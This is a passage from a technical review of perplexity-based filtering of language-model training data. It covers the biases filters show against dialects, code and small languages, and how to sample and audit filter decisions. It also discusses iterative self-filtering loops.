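That is about 2,000 times the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite. At 6 operations per parameter per token, four passes over 240 trillion tokens would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumption implies about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes. The two fits give similar totals but imply very different training runs, and both extend the trend from a pool 24,000 times smaller, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Small samples also contain few duplicates, while the full pool contains many.

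The result applies only partly to perplexity filtering. The argument about room for separate patterns doesn't depend on how a filter scores documents, so it should weaken the case for discarding high-perplexity junk when the final model is large. The filter that removed repetitive documents also matters here, because a reference model trained on the same pool usually gives such text a low perplexity. At every level of compute, at least two other datasets did better than the one with repetitive documents removed. But perplexity filters usually run on text that has already passed through rules like RefinedWeb's, and the experiment didn't test what a perplexity filter would add at that stage.

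Most developers of large English models are limited more by compute than by text, and Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to help them. Many other languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate the supply of filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian to be on the order of 100 million tokens, less than the sample in the experiment. Clean-text perplexity filters remain common for smaller languages, where discarding half the pool may do more harm than good. Developers working in these languages have good reason to try removing only a little text, or using no perplexity filter at all, before removing more.

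## Good text the filter removes and bad text it keeps

Perplexity filters mistakenly remove some text that a model could usefully learn from and keep some text from which it would learn little or learn the wrong things. These mistakes depend on the reference model's training corpus, because text that is unusual in one corpus can be common in another. The table gives the perplexity to expect for several kinds of text.

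| Text | Clean-text model trained on Wikipedia | Same-pool model trained on web text and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatty comment | High | Middling |
| Specialist forum post | High | High |
| Page in a rare dialect or language | High | High |
| Program code | High | Low |
| Page built from a template | Varies | Low |
| Fluent but false article | Low | Low to middling |

Low selection with the Wikipedia model and high selection with the same-pool model would both lose the code, for opposite reasons.

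### Speech, jargon and dialect

A few unexpected words can make a document's perplexity score much worse. Suppose someone complains about a late bus in ten tokens of standard English, and a model trained on Wikipedia needs 4 bits for each token. The perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. Someone else makes the same complaint but replaces three of the standard words with "nah", "gonna" and "lol", which need 12 bits each. The average rises to 6.4 bits and the perplexity to 84, although the other seven tokens are as predictable as before.

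Jargon has the same effect. A potter would understand "The glaze crawled because the bisque was dusty," but hardly any of its word sequences occur in an encyclopedia. These two effects explain why the worst-scoring third of *CCNet* included valid blog comments and specialist forums, while journalism was in the best-scoring third.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, measured whose writing a filter favours. They rebuilt the quality classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, which learned to distinguish ordinary web text from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

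Among opinion pieces, those about the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average, but each of these effects was small. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a 1-point gain. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

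These results come from a classifier, and a perplexity filter with similar reference text may behave differently. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page describing their creator. It used those descriptions to identify each site's subject and, for individuals, their occupation, then scored another page from the same site with ten filters, including a 5-gram Wikipedia model like CCNet's. Across 50 subjects, the correlation between the perplexity filter's average scores and those of a classifier also trained on Wikipedia was only 0.38.

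The next table shows which groups the perplexity filter placed most often in the best-scoring and worst-scoring tenths of all pages. If scores were unrelated to subject and occupation, each tenth would contain about 10% of every group.

| | Most often in the best tenth | Most often in the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Law (24%), research and universities (20%), religion (19%) | Women's fashion (24%), online shops (23%), equipment (21%) |
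| Occupation | Law clerk (30%), litigator (26%), vice-chair (25%) | Jewellery designer (17%), lighting designer (16%), fashion designer (15%) |

Some of this filtering is reasonable. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from heavily filtered subjects and found lists of product names and specifications, often from sites that had probably relied on pictures. A language model can learn little from a list of lamp models, but a filter that removes such pages also removes much of the vocabulary of lighting design.

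Nearly all the filters in the study, including the perplexity filter, favoured individuals' websites over organisations', even among sites on the same subject. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to score better because they can afford editors to polish their writing. Organisations' pages contained more repetition and more strings that weren't words. Informal writing in comment threads may still score badly, because the threads are probably less tidy than the websites in this study.

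Dialect is a harder case because its unexpected wording follows its own grammatical rules. Speakers of African American Language, a variety of English, can leave out "is" in a sentence such as "She late again". Adjectives rarely come directly after "she" in Wikipedia, so a model trained on it gives "late" a very low probability, and the same happens every time the writer uses this construction.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on about 235,000 web documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language and as many labelled as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. One of the 16 was an n-gram perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, but most were classifiers, so the result is better evidence about quality filters in general than about perplexity filters. Wikipedia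 may not be the main cause of the difference, since two of the three exceptions used it as an example of good text.

The labels are also a serious weakness. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check texts from another corpus, C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 31% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter test used texts with a probability of at least 0.8. If many of those were also keyword lists, the result partly reflects how filters treat such lists, which they ought to remove.

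When good text and junk both get high perplexities, a developer can give high-perplexity documents a lower chance of selection instead of deleting them all. The classifier filters for GPT-3 and the Pile worked this way, according to Lucy and colleagues, and a perplexity filter could too. Suppose a developer keeps all of the lowest-perplexity third, half of the middle third and a tenth of the highest, chosen at random. A pottery forum with 1,000 posts in the highest third would keep about 100 of them, whereas deleting that whole third would leave none. This preserves some variety, but the developer would also keep about a tenth of the junk in that third, because random sampling doesn't separate good text from junk.

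### Languages with little reference text

A small corpus contains fewer of the word sequences that occur in normal writing, so a reference model trained on it can assign high perplexity to good text. Suppose a model's loss is 5 bits per token on sequences that were in its training corpus and 12 on sequences that weren't. If the English model's corpus contains 90% of the sequences in a well-written page, the average loss is 5.7 bits and the perplexity is 52. If the Gujarati model's smaller corpus contains only 40% of the sequences in an equally good page, the average is 9.2 bits and the perplexity is 588. A shared cut-off of 500 would keep the English page and discard the Gujarati one.

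Ranking pages separately within each language, as CCNet does, prevents a weak model from filtering out a whole language, but the model may still rank the pages in that language poorly.

Ranking each language separately doesn't help a page that mixes languages. Suppose a Polish bakery's page describes the business in English and then repeats the description in Polish. An English model might need 5 bits per token for the first half and 13 for the second. If the halves have the same number of tokens, the page averages 9 bits per token, which gives it a perplexity of 512, compared with 32 for the English half alone.

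Pages that mix languages are common enough to affect which regions' pages a filter keeps. Lucy and colleagues found more non-English paragraphs on websites from regions that scored low on detectors of English. The detectors also mistook some English for another language, especially when it contained names of products or foreign places. The perplexity filter ranked subjects much as one of these detectors did, with a correlation of 0.86. CCNet already computes perplexity paragraph by paragraph, so a team could score each paragraph with the model for its own language, though it would also have to identify each paragraph's language.

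Another option is to filter only the noisy sources, as *DunbaaBERT* did to preserve a variety of styles. Its filter compared each line with Urdu Wikipedia and subtracted penalties for signs of junk, such as a high share of Latin letters. Like a perplexity filter, the penalty for Latin letters could remove good text, because Urdu speakers often switch into English or write Urdu in Latin script. The threshold was lenient and removed only 7.4% of the 18.6 million lines in the noisy collection.

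### Code, papers and the subject mix

Program code is full of brackets, indentation and short variable names. Wikipedia contains little of this, so a model trained on it gives code a high perplexity. Idahl and colleagues list code, along with conversation and technical writing, among the valuable text that perplexity filters penalise. But a model trained on a pool with plenty of code can predict much of it easily. For example, only a few continuations are likely after "for i in range(".

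When Ankner and colleagues applied high selection to the Pile, the filter removed much of the technical text because it was too easy to predict. The two main web sources nearly doubled their shares of the dataset, while PubMed Central (medical papers), ArXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science papers) and GitHub (code) each fell to a third or less of their original share. Middle selection on Dolma also shifted the mix towards general web text, but by less.

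At the same time, scores for symbolic problem solving fell in all four of the main comparisons:

| Corpus and final model | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pile, 1 billion | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 4.40 | 3.30 |

The paper doesn't establish that the models got worse at symbolic problems because they had seen less code and fewer academic papers, and some of its other results don't fit that explanation. When the team kept only the top 25% of the Pile, which should have removed even more technical text, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 3.73, slightly above the unfiltered model. Keeping the top 75% gave 3.81. Low selection, which should have kept most of the code, gave 3.54, no better than the unfiltered model.

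These differences are too small to prove much either way. All the scores are close to random guessing, and the team ran each experiment only twice. The larger losses at 3 billion parameters are harder to dismiss. But the ten symbolic tasks test skills such as arithmetic, solving logic puzzles and closing brackets in the right order. None involves writing a program, so they only indirectly test what a model loses when a filter removes code. Ankner and colleagues recommend studying tasks that match the removed sources more closely.

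Seo and colleagues found a larger loss on Dolma, about 5 points for both the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 137-million-parameter one. They suspect the filter discarded small but useful amounts of mathematics and code.

They also filtered a pool that was almost entirely GitHub code, so the filter could replace little of the code with web pages. The average score on six symbolic tasks rose from 9.51 to 11.21 for the larger model, mostly because of a single task, closing brackets, and fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82, for the smaller one. The big loss seen on Dolma did not recur, which is some evidence that the damage comes from ranking code against other text.

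The natural remedy is to rank each source separately. Suppose a pool contains 600 web pages, 200 code files and 200 papers, and the code and papers all have lower perplexities than the web pages. High selection at 50% would keep 500 web pages and no code or papers. Applying the same rule within each source would keep 300 web pages, 100 code files and 100 papers. Seo and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for their own filter, adding a small collection of code or mathematics after filtering.

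### Repetition and templates

Junk can be very easy to predict. Suppose a page is a five-token slogan repeated 100 times. A neural model might need 8 bits for each token the first time and 0.1 bits for each one after that, because it can copy the slogan from its context. The average over the 500 tokens is 0.18 bits, for a perplexity of about 1.13. The model can do this without having seen the slogan in training, so low selection would keep the page even with a neural reference model trained only on clean text. Seo and colleagues cite earlier findings that perplexity filtering often misclassifies repetitive noise as valid text.

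Repeating a slogan 100 times on a page does little to lower the page's perplexity under an n-gram model. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens to predict the next one and can't copy from further back, so the page scores about the same as the slogan would on its own. But the repetition doesn't raise the perplexity either, so a CCNet-style filter may keep all 100 copies if the slogan is made of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

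Templates produce a similar result across pages. A directory site might have thousands of pages that read "Looking for a trusted plumber in Ludlow?", with a different town on each. A model trained on text from the same pool, including some of these pages, might need 0.2 bits for each of 55 fixed tokens and 8 bits for each of the 5 that vary. That averages 0.85 bits per token, a perplexity of 1.8.

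Deduplication should therefore come before scoring. CCNet ignores numbers when it compares paragraphs, so it would treat "14 plumbers near you" and "17 plumbers near you" as copies, but it would not match the paragraphs that name different towns. To save memory, it compares paragraphs only within blocks of about 3% of a snapshot, so it also misses some exact copies. In a test on a single file, checking the file only against itself left 42% of its characters, while checking it against 100 files, about two blocks' worth, left 28%.

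Trimming both ends of the perplexity ranking can remove slogans and templates that deduplication misses, since these tend to collect at the low-perplexity end when the model was trained on the same pool of text. Yu and colleagues discarded 5% at each end. Software licences and routine code also collect at the low end, so a team that wants to keep them should trim within each source. Trimming is less useful with a CCNet-style model, because a repeated slogan may fall anywhere in the ranking.

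A team can also combine perplexity with another score, such as a measure of repeated phrases or a quality classifier. This works best when the two scores are wrong about different pages, as seems to be the case for the Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter, given their low correlation. Suppose each score alone would remove 30% of the good pages and 80% of the junk, and their decisions are independent. If the team deletes only the pages that both scores would remove, it loses 9% of the good pages but removes only 64% of the junk.

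Filtering by another score alone is no safer than filtering by perplexity. Seo and colleagues inspected the pages scored highest and lowest by a fastText classifier trained on question-and-answer text, the kind of classifier that had performed best in Li and colleagues' comparison. Many pages that scored 0% were well-formed news articles, and many that scored 100% were obvious nonsense.

Requiring both scores to agree before removing text makes sense if losing good text is worse than keeping some junk. That is more likely for a large model with a long training run, where Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text worked best. A small model, or one trained with little compute, has more to gain from removing the extra junk.

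### Fluent falsehood

Perplexity depends on how often similar wording occurs in the reference model's training text, and people often repeat false claims. Suppose a corpus contains 40 statements that Napoleon was unusually short and 10 that he was of average height. A model trained on it might give the false claim four times the probability of the true one. The false sentence's negative log probability would then be 2 bits lower, and it would have the lower perplexity.

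A false statement barely raises a document's perplexity, even when the model has learned the right answer. For example, a 500-token article about Australia might name Sydney as the capital instead of Canberra. If the wrong name adds 3 bits to the total loss, the average rises by 0.006 bits per token and the perplexity by 0.4%, far less than the effect of ordinary differences in style.

N-gram models miss many kinds of nonsense. If someone shuffles the sentences of an article, a 5-gram model gives the shuffled version nearly the same score as the original, because only the first few tokens of each sentence have a new context.

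Gururangan and colleagues used their GPT-3 classifier to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. The classifier's scores for 12,100 essays from an English exam were only weakly correlated with the essays' grades (0.12). The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored highest. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on a perplexity filter, but there is no obvious reason it would do better, since it also scores wording rather than facts.

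Combining scores doesn't solve this problem unless one of them measures accuracy. Idahl and colleagues' models label 18 properties, including writing quality, depth of reasoning and commercial bias, but not whether a text's claims are true. A developer who cares about accuracy has to choose trustworthy sources or check the claims, which is much harder to do for billions of pages.

The main protection against falsehood may be the amount of correct text in the pool. When Mohri and colleagues checked Common Crawl, they found far more correct text than text contradicting it. A perplexity filter could weaken that protection if the correct explanations are in specialist forums and a myth is repeated in well-written magazine articles.

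## How people check the filter's decisions

A perplexity score can't show whether a document is worth keeping, so developers read samples of the text. The right sample depends on its purpose. Documents near a possible threshold are the most useful for setting it. Developers need a random sample to estimate how often the filter is wrong, and they have to read removed documents to notice that a kind of text is disappearing.

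### Reading samples to set a threshold

*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DeMix Corpora, a 22-trillion-token collection built from public datasets, many of them already filtered. The team scored the text with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, read high-perplexity samples from each dataset, and chose a separate threshold for each dataset. The filter removed about 2% of the data.

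According to the paper, the team inspected samples with high perplexity but removed those with "extremely low perplexity". This is probably a slip, because the team next trained a quality classifier with low-perplexity text among its good examples and high-perplexity text among its bad ones. That would be an odd choice if they had just deleted low-perplexity text as junk. If the wording is correct, the team inspected text from the opposite end of the ranking, so the inspection is little help in judging the text they removed.

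The team also noticed that most high-perplexity samples were short, as expected, since length affects perplexity. Someone who reads only the highest-perplexity samples may therefore see mostly fragments and learn little about where to set the cutoff for long documents. For this reason, the team gave long samples extra weight when choosing bad examples for the classifier.

Checking a filter on text in many languages requires people who can read each language. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, which a large research collaboration assembled to train the BLOOM model. Participants selected the sources for about 62% of the text. The rest came from the web corpus OSCAR, which native speakers helped to filter. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, fluent speakers chose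 the thresholds and word lists separately for each language.

For the selected sources, participants used a tool that showed what each cleaning step did to individual documents and estimated how much of the dataset it would remove. They could change a step, look at the effect and change it again. This is better than reading documents and then guessing a number, because people can see what a setting would delete, and how much, before they choose it.

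*CulturaX* (2023), which describes a corpus in 167 languages, criticises the thresholds that native speakers set for 13 languages in ROOTS. The speakers worked from small samples, and some of their thresholds fell almost outside the range of values in the full dataset, so those filters removed almost nothing. If the worst 2% of documents have extreme scores, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and the speaker checking it can't tell how high the scores go.

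The *CulturaX* team instead computed thresholds from percentiles of each measure's distribution. A percentile can't fall outside the data, and nobody has to speak the language to compute it. But it doesn't depend on whether the text beyond it is bad. A team could keep thresholds within the data and still check the text's quality by using percentiles of the full dataset to choose which documents to read, then letting speakers of the language decide where to cut.

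### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a share p of the kept documents is bad. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains no bad ones is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the documents are bad, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if a reader finds no bad documents in 300, the team can say with 95% confidence that the bad share is below about 1%. For a sample of n documents with no bad ones, this limit is about 3/n, so it is about 3% for 100 documents and 0.1% for 3,000. If the reader finds three bad documents in 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the limit rises to 2.6%.

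The size of the corpus barely affects this calculation, so spot-checks are practical for web text. However, the calculation gives only the proportion of documents that are bad. In a corpus of a billion documents, just under 1% is still nearly 10 million bad documents.

Small samples often miss rare text. If a dialect makes up one document in 1,000, 37% of random samples of 1,000 documents contain none of it. A reader needs about 3,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the filter deleted every document in the dialect, a sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain none, but that would often happen even if the filter had deleted none of them.

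Reading removed text improves the odds of noticing that the filter has deleted a whole dialect. If the dialect makes up one in 1,000 documents in the pool, and the filter deletes 30% of the pool, including all of the dialect, then one in 300 deleted documents is in the dialect. A random sample of 1,000 deletions has a 96% chance of containing at least one of these documents. The reader still has to recognise the dialect and suspect a pattern from about three examples.

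The same problem can hide the failure of a whole language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to audit 205 single-language parts of five public datasets. The volunteers took 100 random lines from each part and marked whether each line was in the right language, whether it was language at all and, in the translation datasets, whether the translation was correct. They found no correct lines in 15 parts, which by the calculation above puts the correct share of each below about 3%.

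Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contained ordinary web text rather than translations. The table compares two averages of their quality, one that weights every language equally and one that weights each language by its amount of text.

| Dataset | Correct lines, languages weighted equally | Correct lines, languages weighted by size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSCAR | 87.2% | 98.7% |
| mC4 | 72.4% | 92.7% |

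Seven of the 51 OSCAR languages in the audit had no correct lines. A random sample from all of OSCAR would still look nearly clean, because most of it would be good text in large languages. The audit's figures are rough, since one person judged each line and the team deliberately included the smallest languages, but the failures in those seven languages are too large to be sampling error.

In the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, an English speaker could check 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes, though someone unfamiliar with a language sometimes needed two hours with dictionaries and web searches. They found that even people who were not proficient in a language could easily detect the main problems. This supports using spot-checks to find gross failures, such as text in the wrong language, but it is weaker evidence that readers can judge finer differences in quality.

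Overall accuracy can also be misleading when one kind of document is rare. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* compares the decisions of three quality classifiers with annotators' labels of good or bad for 100 Arabic texts. On the 50 texts that Common Crawl had extracted, two of the classifiers were right 94% and 92% of the time, but neither found any of the good texts. The published scores imply that only three of the 50 were good, so the classifier with 94% accuracy had rejected every text.

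The remaining classifier found all three good texts but also accepted 22 of the 47 bad ones, so its accuracy was 56%. On 50 texts from a better extraction tool, about half of which were good, its accuracy was 92%. A team should therefore report separately how much good text the filter removes and how much bad text it keeps, and the sample should include enough of each kind to measure both.

### A sampling plan

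These calculations suggest dividing the documents into groups and sampling each one separately. Suppose a filter removes the 30% of documents with the highest perplexity in each language. For one language, a team might read 700 documents and get these results:

| Part of the ranking | Share of the pool | Documents read | Judged good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept, far from the cut-off | 65% | 300 | 297 |
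| Kept, just inside the cut-off | 5% | 100 | 80 |
| Removed, just outside the cut-off | 5% | 100 | 40 |
| Removed, further out | 20% | 150 | 30 |
| Removed, highest perplexities | 5% | 50 | 2 |

The team has to weight each group by its share of the pool. The bad documents that the filter kept make up 65% × 0.01 + 5% × 0.20 = 1.65% of the pool, which is 2.4% of everything it kept. Without weighting, the 23 bad documents among the 400 kept ones in the sample would give 5.8%, because the sample over-represents documents near the cut-off.

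The good documents that the filter removed make up 5% × 0.40 + 20% × 0.20 + 5% × 0.04 = 6.2% of the pool, or about one in 12 of all the good documents. Most of them are well beyond the cut-off, so a team that read only borderline cases would miss them.

The borderline documents help the team decide whether to move the cut-off. Here, 80% of documents just inside the cut-off are good, compared with 40% just outside, so it is about right if a document is worth keeping when it is more likely good than bad. If 70% of those just outside were good, the team should loosen the filter. Middle selection has two cut-offs, so the team would have to sample around both.

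Reading 700 documents at 30 seconds each takes about six hours. Doing this for all 48 languages that *CCNet* scored would take 280 hours and require readers of every language. A faster plan is to read 100 documents per language, as in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, and to read 700 only where the small sample looks bad. The 100 should include both removed and kept documents.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to check rare kinds of text, because nearly all the sampled documents will be something else. Someone who knows a dialect can instead collect 200 examples from the raw pool, using known websites or typical phrases, and look up the filter's decisions. If the filter removed 120 of them, its removal rate for those examples is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 30% for the pool as a whole. The examples may not represent the whole dialect, but they give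 far stronger evidence of a problem than a random sample of 1,000 documents, which would contain about one document in the dialect. This method only works for text that somebody has thought to look for, so the team still needs the random sample of removed documents to find other problems.

Readers should not know a document's score or the filter's decision, since either could influence their judgment. Their mistakes distort the estimated share of bad text most when bad text is rare. Suppose 2% of documents are bad, and a reader recognises 80% of the bad ones but marks 10% of the good ones as bad. The reader would report a bad share of 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.4%, nearly six times the true figure. A larger sample would not correct this. Having several people label the same documents at least shows how much their judgments differ.

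### Whether people can recognise useful training text

The sampling plan depends on readers being able to tell which documents would help a model. Li and colleagues tested this in *DataComp-LM*, their comparison of filters. They drew 499 random documents from web text that had already been through rule-based filtering and deduplication, and had 16 English-speaking graduate students and professors in AI label them as good or bad for training a language model. Each document's final label was the majority vote of three people.

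The instructions described the task as subjective. They encouraged annotators to look at the tasks the models would face, consider whether a document would help with everyday requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and watch for harmful content. In the examples provided, a recipe for noodles with mushrooms was good, and the dial-in details for a prayer line were bad. A generic article on the pros and cons of buying a travel book also counted as good, though another reader might well call it filler.

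All three annotators agreed on 281 of the 499 documents, or 56%. On the other 218, exactly one of the three pairs agreed, so the average agreement between two annotators was (281 + 218/3) / 499, or 71%. People who label at random agree at least half the time when there are only two labels. Corrected for chance, the agreement is therefore at most (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

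The team then measured how well each of their filters agreed with the majority labels using ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives 50%. They compared these scores with the benchmark results of 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on each filter's selection.

There was no apparent relationship between how well a filter agreed with people and how well the model trained on its selection performed. The filter that agreed best with people, at about 82%, asked a language model whether a document was useful. The model trained on its selection had a CORE score of about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText classifiers scored above 31. The best and worst fastText classifiers agreed with people almost equally often, about 73% of the time. Filters that agreed more with people gave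 slightly better results on StrategyQA and slightly worse results on SQuAD, two question-answering benchmarks, but agreement explained less than 30% of the variation in each.

Disagreement among the annotators doesn't fully explain this, because the comparisons with individual benchmarks used only the 281 documents they all agreed on. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose documents that are good individually but too similar to one another. Someone who sees one recipe at a time can't tell how many similar recipes the corpus already contains.

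The study's use of ROC-AUC to measure agreement may also matter, because this metric covers the whole ranking, while the filters kept only about the top 15%. A filter could agree with people about which documents are terrible and still choose badly among the good ones, and that choice largely determines what a strict filter keeps.

The study is therefore good evidence against choosing between reasonable filters by how well they match human labels, but weak evidence against spot-checks for gross errors. Rules and deduplication had already removed the worst pages, so the annotators never had to distinguish prose from garbled text or a page in the wrong language. The filter closest to human judgment also outperformed no filter by about one point in the main comparison.

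People may do better with a narrower question, such as how educational a document is. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had 15 annotators rate 511 English documents for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The documents came from a set of about 450,000 that a language model had already rated. The team took 100 documents at each model score from 0 to 4 and all 11 that the model had scored 5. A random sample of 511 would probably have contained none of those 11.

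In a pilot, some annotators misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines, so the team held a training session before the main study. In the main study, at least two of the three annotators gave the same score on 78.5% of documents, and the highest and lowest scores were no more than two points apart on 86%. A few documents had scores more than three points apart. The team read these and concluded that their educational value was a matter of opinion.

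The team used these ratings to choose three large language models as judges, then trained small models to imitate the judges and filter web text in 13 languages. Two-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered text did better than models trained on text selected by the *FineWeb2* rules. With a moderate threshold, the new filter kept 4.8% more text than those rules and improved the average benchmark result by 4.3%. With a stricter threshold, it kept 15.8% less text and improved the average by 6.7%.

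Human ratings can help build a filter that works. But Ali and colleagues did not train models on text selected by judges that agreed poorly with people, so they can't show that agreement made the difference. In the Arabic study, the classifier that did best against human labels was right on 90% of a balanced sample, but filtering with it raised average benchmark accuracy by only 0.26 points. That is less than the variation of about 0.35 points between repeated runs on the team's final dataset.

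A team should read the text to answer questions such as whether it is garbled, what language it is in and what kind of text the filter is removing. To decide which of two plausible selections is better for training, the team should instead train small models on both.

### Whether reading the final corpus gives oversight

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes training a model on filtered text, using it to filter the corpus again, and repeating the process to remove harmful content. One argument for this is oversight, since reading documents is easier than working out what a model has learned from its parameters. Reviewers would sample the final corpus, and Young claims that if the sample were acceptable, "statistical guarantees extend to the full corpus".

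This is correct for the share of unacceptable documents, if reviewers recognise them. Harmfulness may also be easier to judge than usefulness for training. But the guarantee is weak when a few documents can do damage. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one document in a million contains instructions for a weapon, reviewers would have to read about 3 million documents and find none. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain nearly 1,000 with such instructions.

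A sample of kept text also can't show what the filter removed. If one filter deletes only abuse, and another also deletes every forum where people discuss being abused, reviewers might approve both final corpora because every document they read is acceptable. An audit should therefore include the rejected documents. Young mentions reading them, but only as a way to learn how the models evaluate text.

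Reviewers who read one document at a time also miss harm that comes from combining documents. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that are each harmless but together help someone make something dangerous. Young concedes that repeated filtering may make this worse, since it removes the obviously harmful documents and leaves those that look harmless individually. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the problem is not in any single document.

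People can oversee the filtering without repeating it, because they can read a corpus just as easily after one round as after five. Repetition does add a record of how successive models scored the same document, which could direct reviewers to cases where the models disagreed. Nobody has tested this proposal, so it's unclear how useful those records would be.

A team that repeats the filter should sample each round's deletions separately. If each round removes half of the remaining documents, only about 3% of all deletions after five rounds come from the fifth. A random sample of 1,000 from all the deletions would include about 32 from that round, too few to show whether the latest model had begun to reject a new kind of text.

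Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, propose a method for checking corrections to large datasets before accepting them, which they tried on a corpus of Swedish parliamentary records. After someone proposes a revision, automatic tests check for known problems, and a person then reviews a random sample of the individual changes, including deletions. If enough of the changes are correct, the revision becomes the new version. Otherwise, the dataset stays as it was.

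Under their assumptions, the number of errors eventually falls to zero. If a revision makes λ changes for every remaining error and a fraction r of the changes are wrong, the expected number of errors is multiplied by

1 − 2λ(1/2 − r)

With λ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, each accepted revision leaves 84% of the errors. If more than half of the changes are wrong, the number of errors grows, and the check is meant to reject such revisions. The method also allows for careless checkers who approve some changes without really judging them. If they do this 10% of the time, the requirement rises from 15 correct changes out of 20 to 17 (15/0.9, rounded up).

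The guarantee doesn't apply to a perplexity filter, because it requires a true version of the data that makes each change either right or wrong. Someone can check a scanned word against the printed page, but there is no comparable reference for deciding whether a forum post belongs in a training corpus. The method also assumes that the effects of separate changes add up, so it wouldn't detect harm from combinations of documents.

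A filter changes a dataset only by deleting text, so a team can check its decisions by reading a sample of the rejected documents while it can still restore them. The team also needs to read a sample of the kept text to find junk that the filter missed. It can automate part of the checking by saving documents that readers judged good in earlier spot-checks and having a program report how many of them each new round would delete.

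## What changes when filtering is repeated

After training a model on filtered text, a team can use it to rescore the corpus, select again and train another model. Some versions of this loop have no effect after the first round, and others only have the same effect as a stricter first round. The new risk comes from retraining the scorer on its own selections, which changes the ranking of documents from round to round.

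### The loop and its variants

A self-filtering loop has five steps:

1. Start with the raw pool and call it C₀.
2. Train a scorer on the current selection, Cₙ.
3. Score documents with it.
4. Keep the documents whose scores pass the test, and call them Cₙ₊₁.
5. Return to step 2, or stop and train the final model on the latest selection.

The team can skip step 2 after the first round and keep using the same scorer. At step 3, the team can score only the documents in Cₙ (nested selection), so that rejected documents never return, or score the raw pool again and select from all of it. At step 4, it can use either an absolute cut-off, such as a perplexity of 50, or a percentile. The table shows what a second round does in each case.

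| Scorer | Cut-off | Nested selection | Fresh choice from the raw pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Absolute | Removes nothing | Makes the same selection again |
| Fixed | Percentile | Equals one stricter cut | Makes the same selection again |
| Retrained | Absolute | Removes an unpredictable amount | May restore some text and drop other text |
| Retrained | Percentile | Removes the same share again, by a new ranking | Keeps the same amount of text, but different documents |

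Nested selection takes less compute than selecting from the whole pool each round, which requires scoring all the text every time. At a selection rate of 50%, each nested round scores half as much text as the one before, so any number of rounds together score less than twice as much text as the first round alone.

When the scorer is retrained only on the kept text, an absolute cut-off has a different effect in every round, because the new model will usually give that text lower perplexities than the previous model did. Low selection, which keeps documents below the cut-off, should therefore soon run out of documents to remove if the cut-off is 50. High selection, which keeps documents above the cut-off, tends to remove text that the previous round chose. With a cut-off of 20, for example, a document with a perplexity of 25 may fall below the cut-off once the model has trained on it.

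In a nested loop, a retrained scorer has also just trained on every document it is about to score. Ankner and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their corpus. A team running a nested loop could avoid it by splitting each selection into halves, training one scorer on each half and using it to score the other, though the two scorers might not be perfectly comparable.

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that never discards data. It scores pairs of images and captions by how well they match, rather than by perplexity. After an initial period of training on everything, the model scores every pair in the full dataset. The highest-scoring pairs, for example the top 30%, then get double weight in the next stretch of training, so they make up 46% of the mix (0.6/1.3) instead of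 30%. The same model continues training on this mix, then scores the full dataset again.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues keep the rejected pairs because a model early in training can't reliably distinguish a hard but useful example from a noisy one. The model may learn the hard example from the unfiltered part of the mix and select it in a later round, whereas nested selection would have deleted it by then.

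### Repeating a fixed filter

Suppose a team removes every document with a perplexity above 50 and then runs the same scorer over what is left. The scorer gives each document the same perplexity as before, and none is above 50, so the second pass removes nothing.

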